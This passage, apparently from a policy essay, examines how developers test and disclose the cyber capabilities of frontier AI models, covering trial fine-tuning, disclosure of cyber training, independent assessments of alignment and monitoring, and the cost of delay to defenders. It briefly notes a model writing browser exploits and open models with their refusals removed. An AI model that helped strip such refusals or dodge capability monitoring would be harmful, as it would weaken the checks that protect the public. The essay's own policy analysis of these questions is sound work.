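A trial also can't establish a model's true ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic alone raised the ceiling on mathematics problems, and a better recipe for cyber training could do the same. A high score after a trial is strong evidence that the model needs more protection, but a low score may only mean that the developer used the wrong recipe or stopped too soon.

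### Disclosing cyber training

Developers could also disclose whether a model was trained on cyber tasks, how many, and what kind. Outside testers would then know when to expect a jump in capability and which skills to test on new tasks. Recording this would take little effort, but publishing it could help competitors and show attackers which methods work. Anthropic already redacts sensitive details about training methods from its Risk Reports.

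A more serious weakness of disclosure is that hacking skill can improve without cyber training. Claude Opus 5 could write browser exploits without specific cyber training, so an outsider would have been wrong to treat the lack of such training as evidence of low risk. A useful disclosure would have to cover coding environments and any shortcuts the model learned in them, which are much harder to summarise.

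Private disclosure to independent testers would avoid some of the commercial problem. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would independently evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Giving such assessors the list of training environments would let them request a test when the list changed. It would also partly address the concern of security company owner John Strand, who told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown they couldn't be trusted to police themselves.

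Frequent automated tests with a safety margin are the best basis for a retesting rule, because they can detect a gain regardless of its cause. Trial fine-tuning is worth its extra risk before a developer releases weights or starts a large run with new cyber environments. Disclosure helps others check the developer's choices, but it can't replace testing.

### The cost to defenders

A positive test can delay defensive work as well as attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would block some legitimate efforts to fix vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The monitors could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

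Models with strong cyber capabilities can help defenders. OpenAI had given Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs by the time it released GPT-6 Cyber in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Every week of delay leaves such flaws open for another week to anyone who finds them independently.

How much this matters depends on what attackers already have. AISI found that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Nick Mo, chief executive of Ridge Security, argued in Infosecurity Magazine that open models with their refusals removed already offer similar abilities, so limiting legitimate customers only makes defence harder. AISI's findings suggest that he overstates the case. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first raised the possibility of Critical capability. If all 27 days were delay, they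 used up about 15 to 22 per cent of the head start that defenders could have had, and a delay of half a year could use up all of it.

Developers can reduce this downside by deciding separately whether to continue training, whether to release a model and who may use its cyber skills. OpenAI gave a few testers access to Astra's advanced abilities at launch and planned to add more approved defenders later. In November, it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical too, but released it to a small group of vetted customers.

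The appropriate response to a test result may also depend on what other developers release. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the same capability level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
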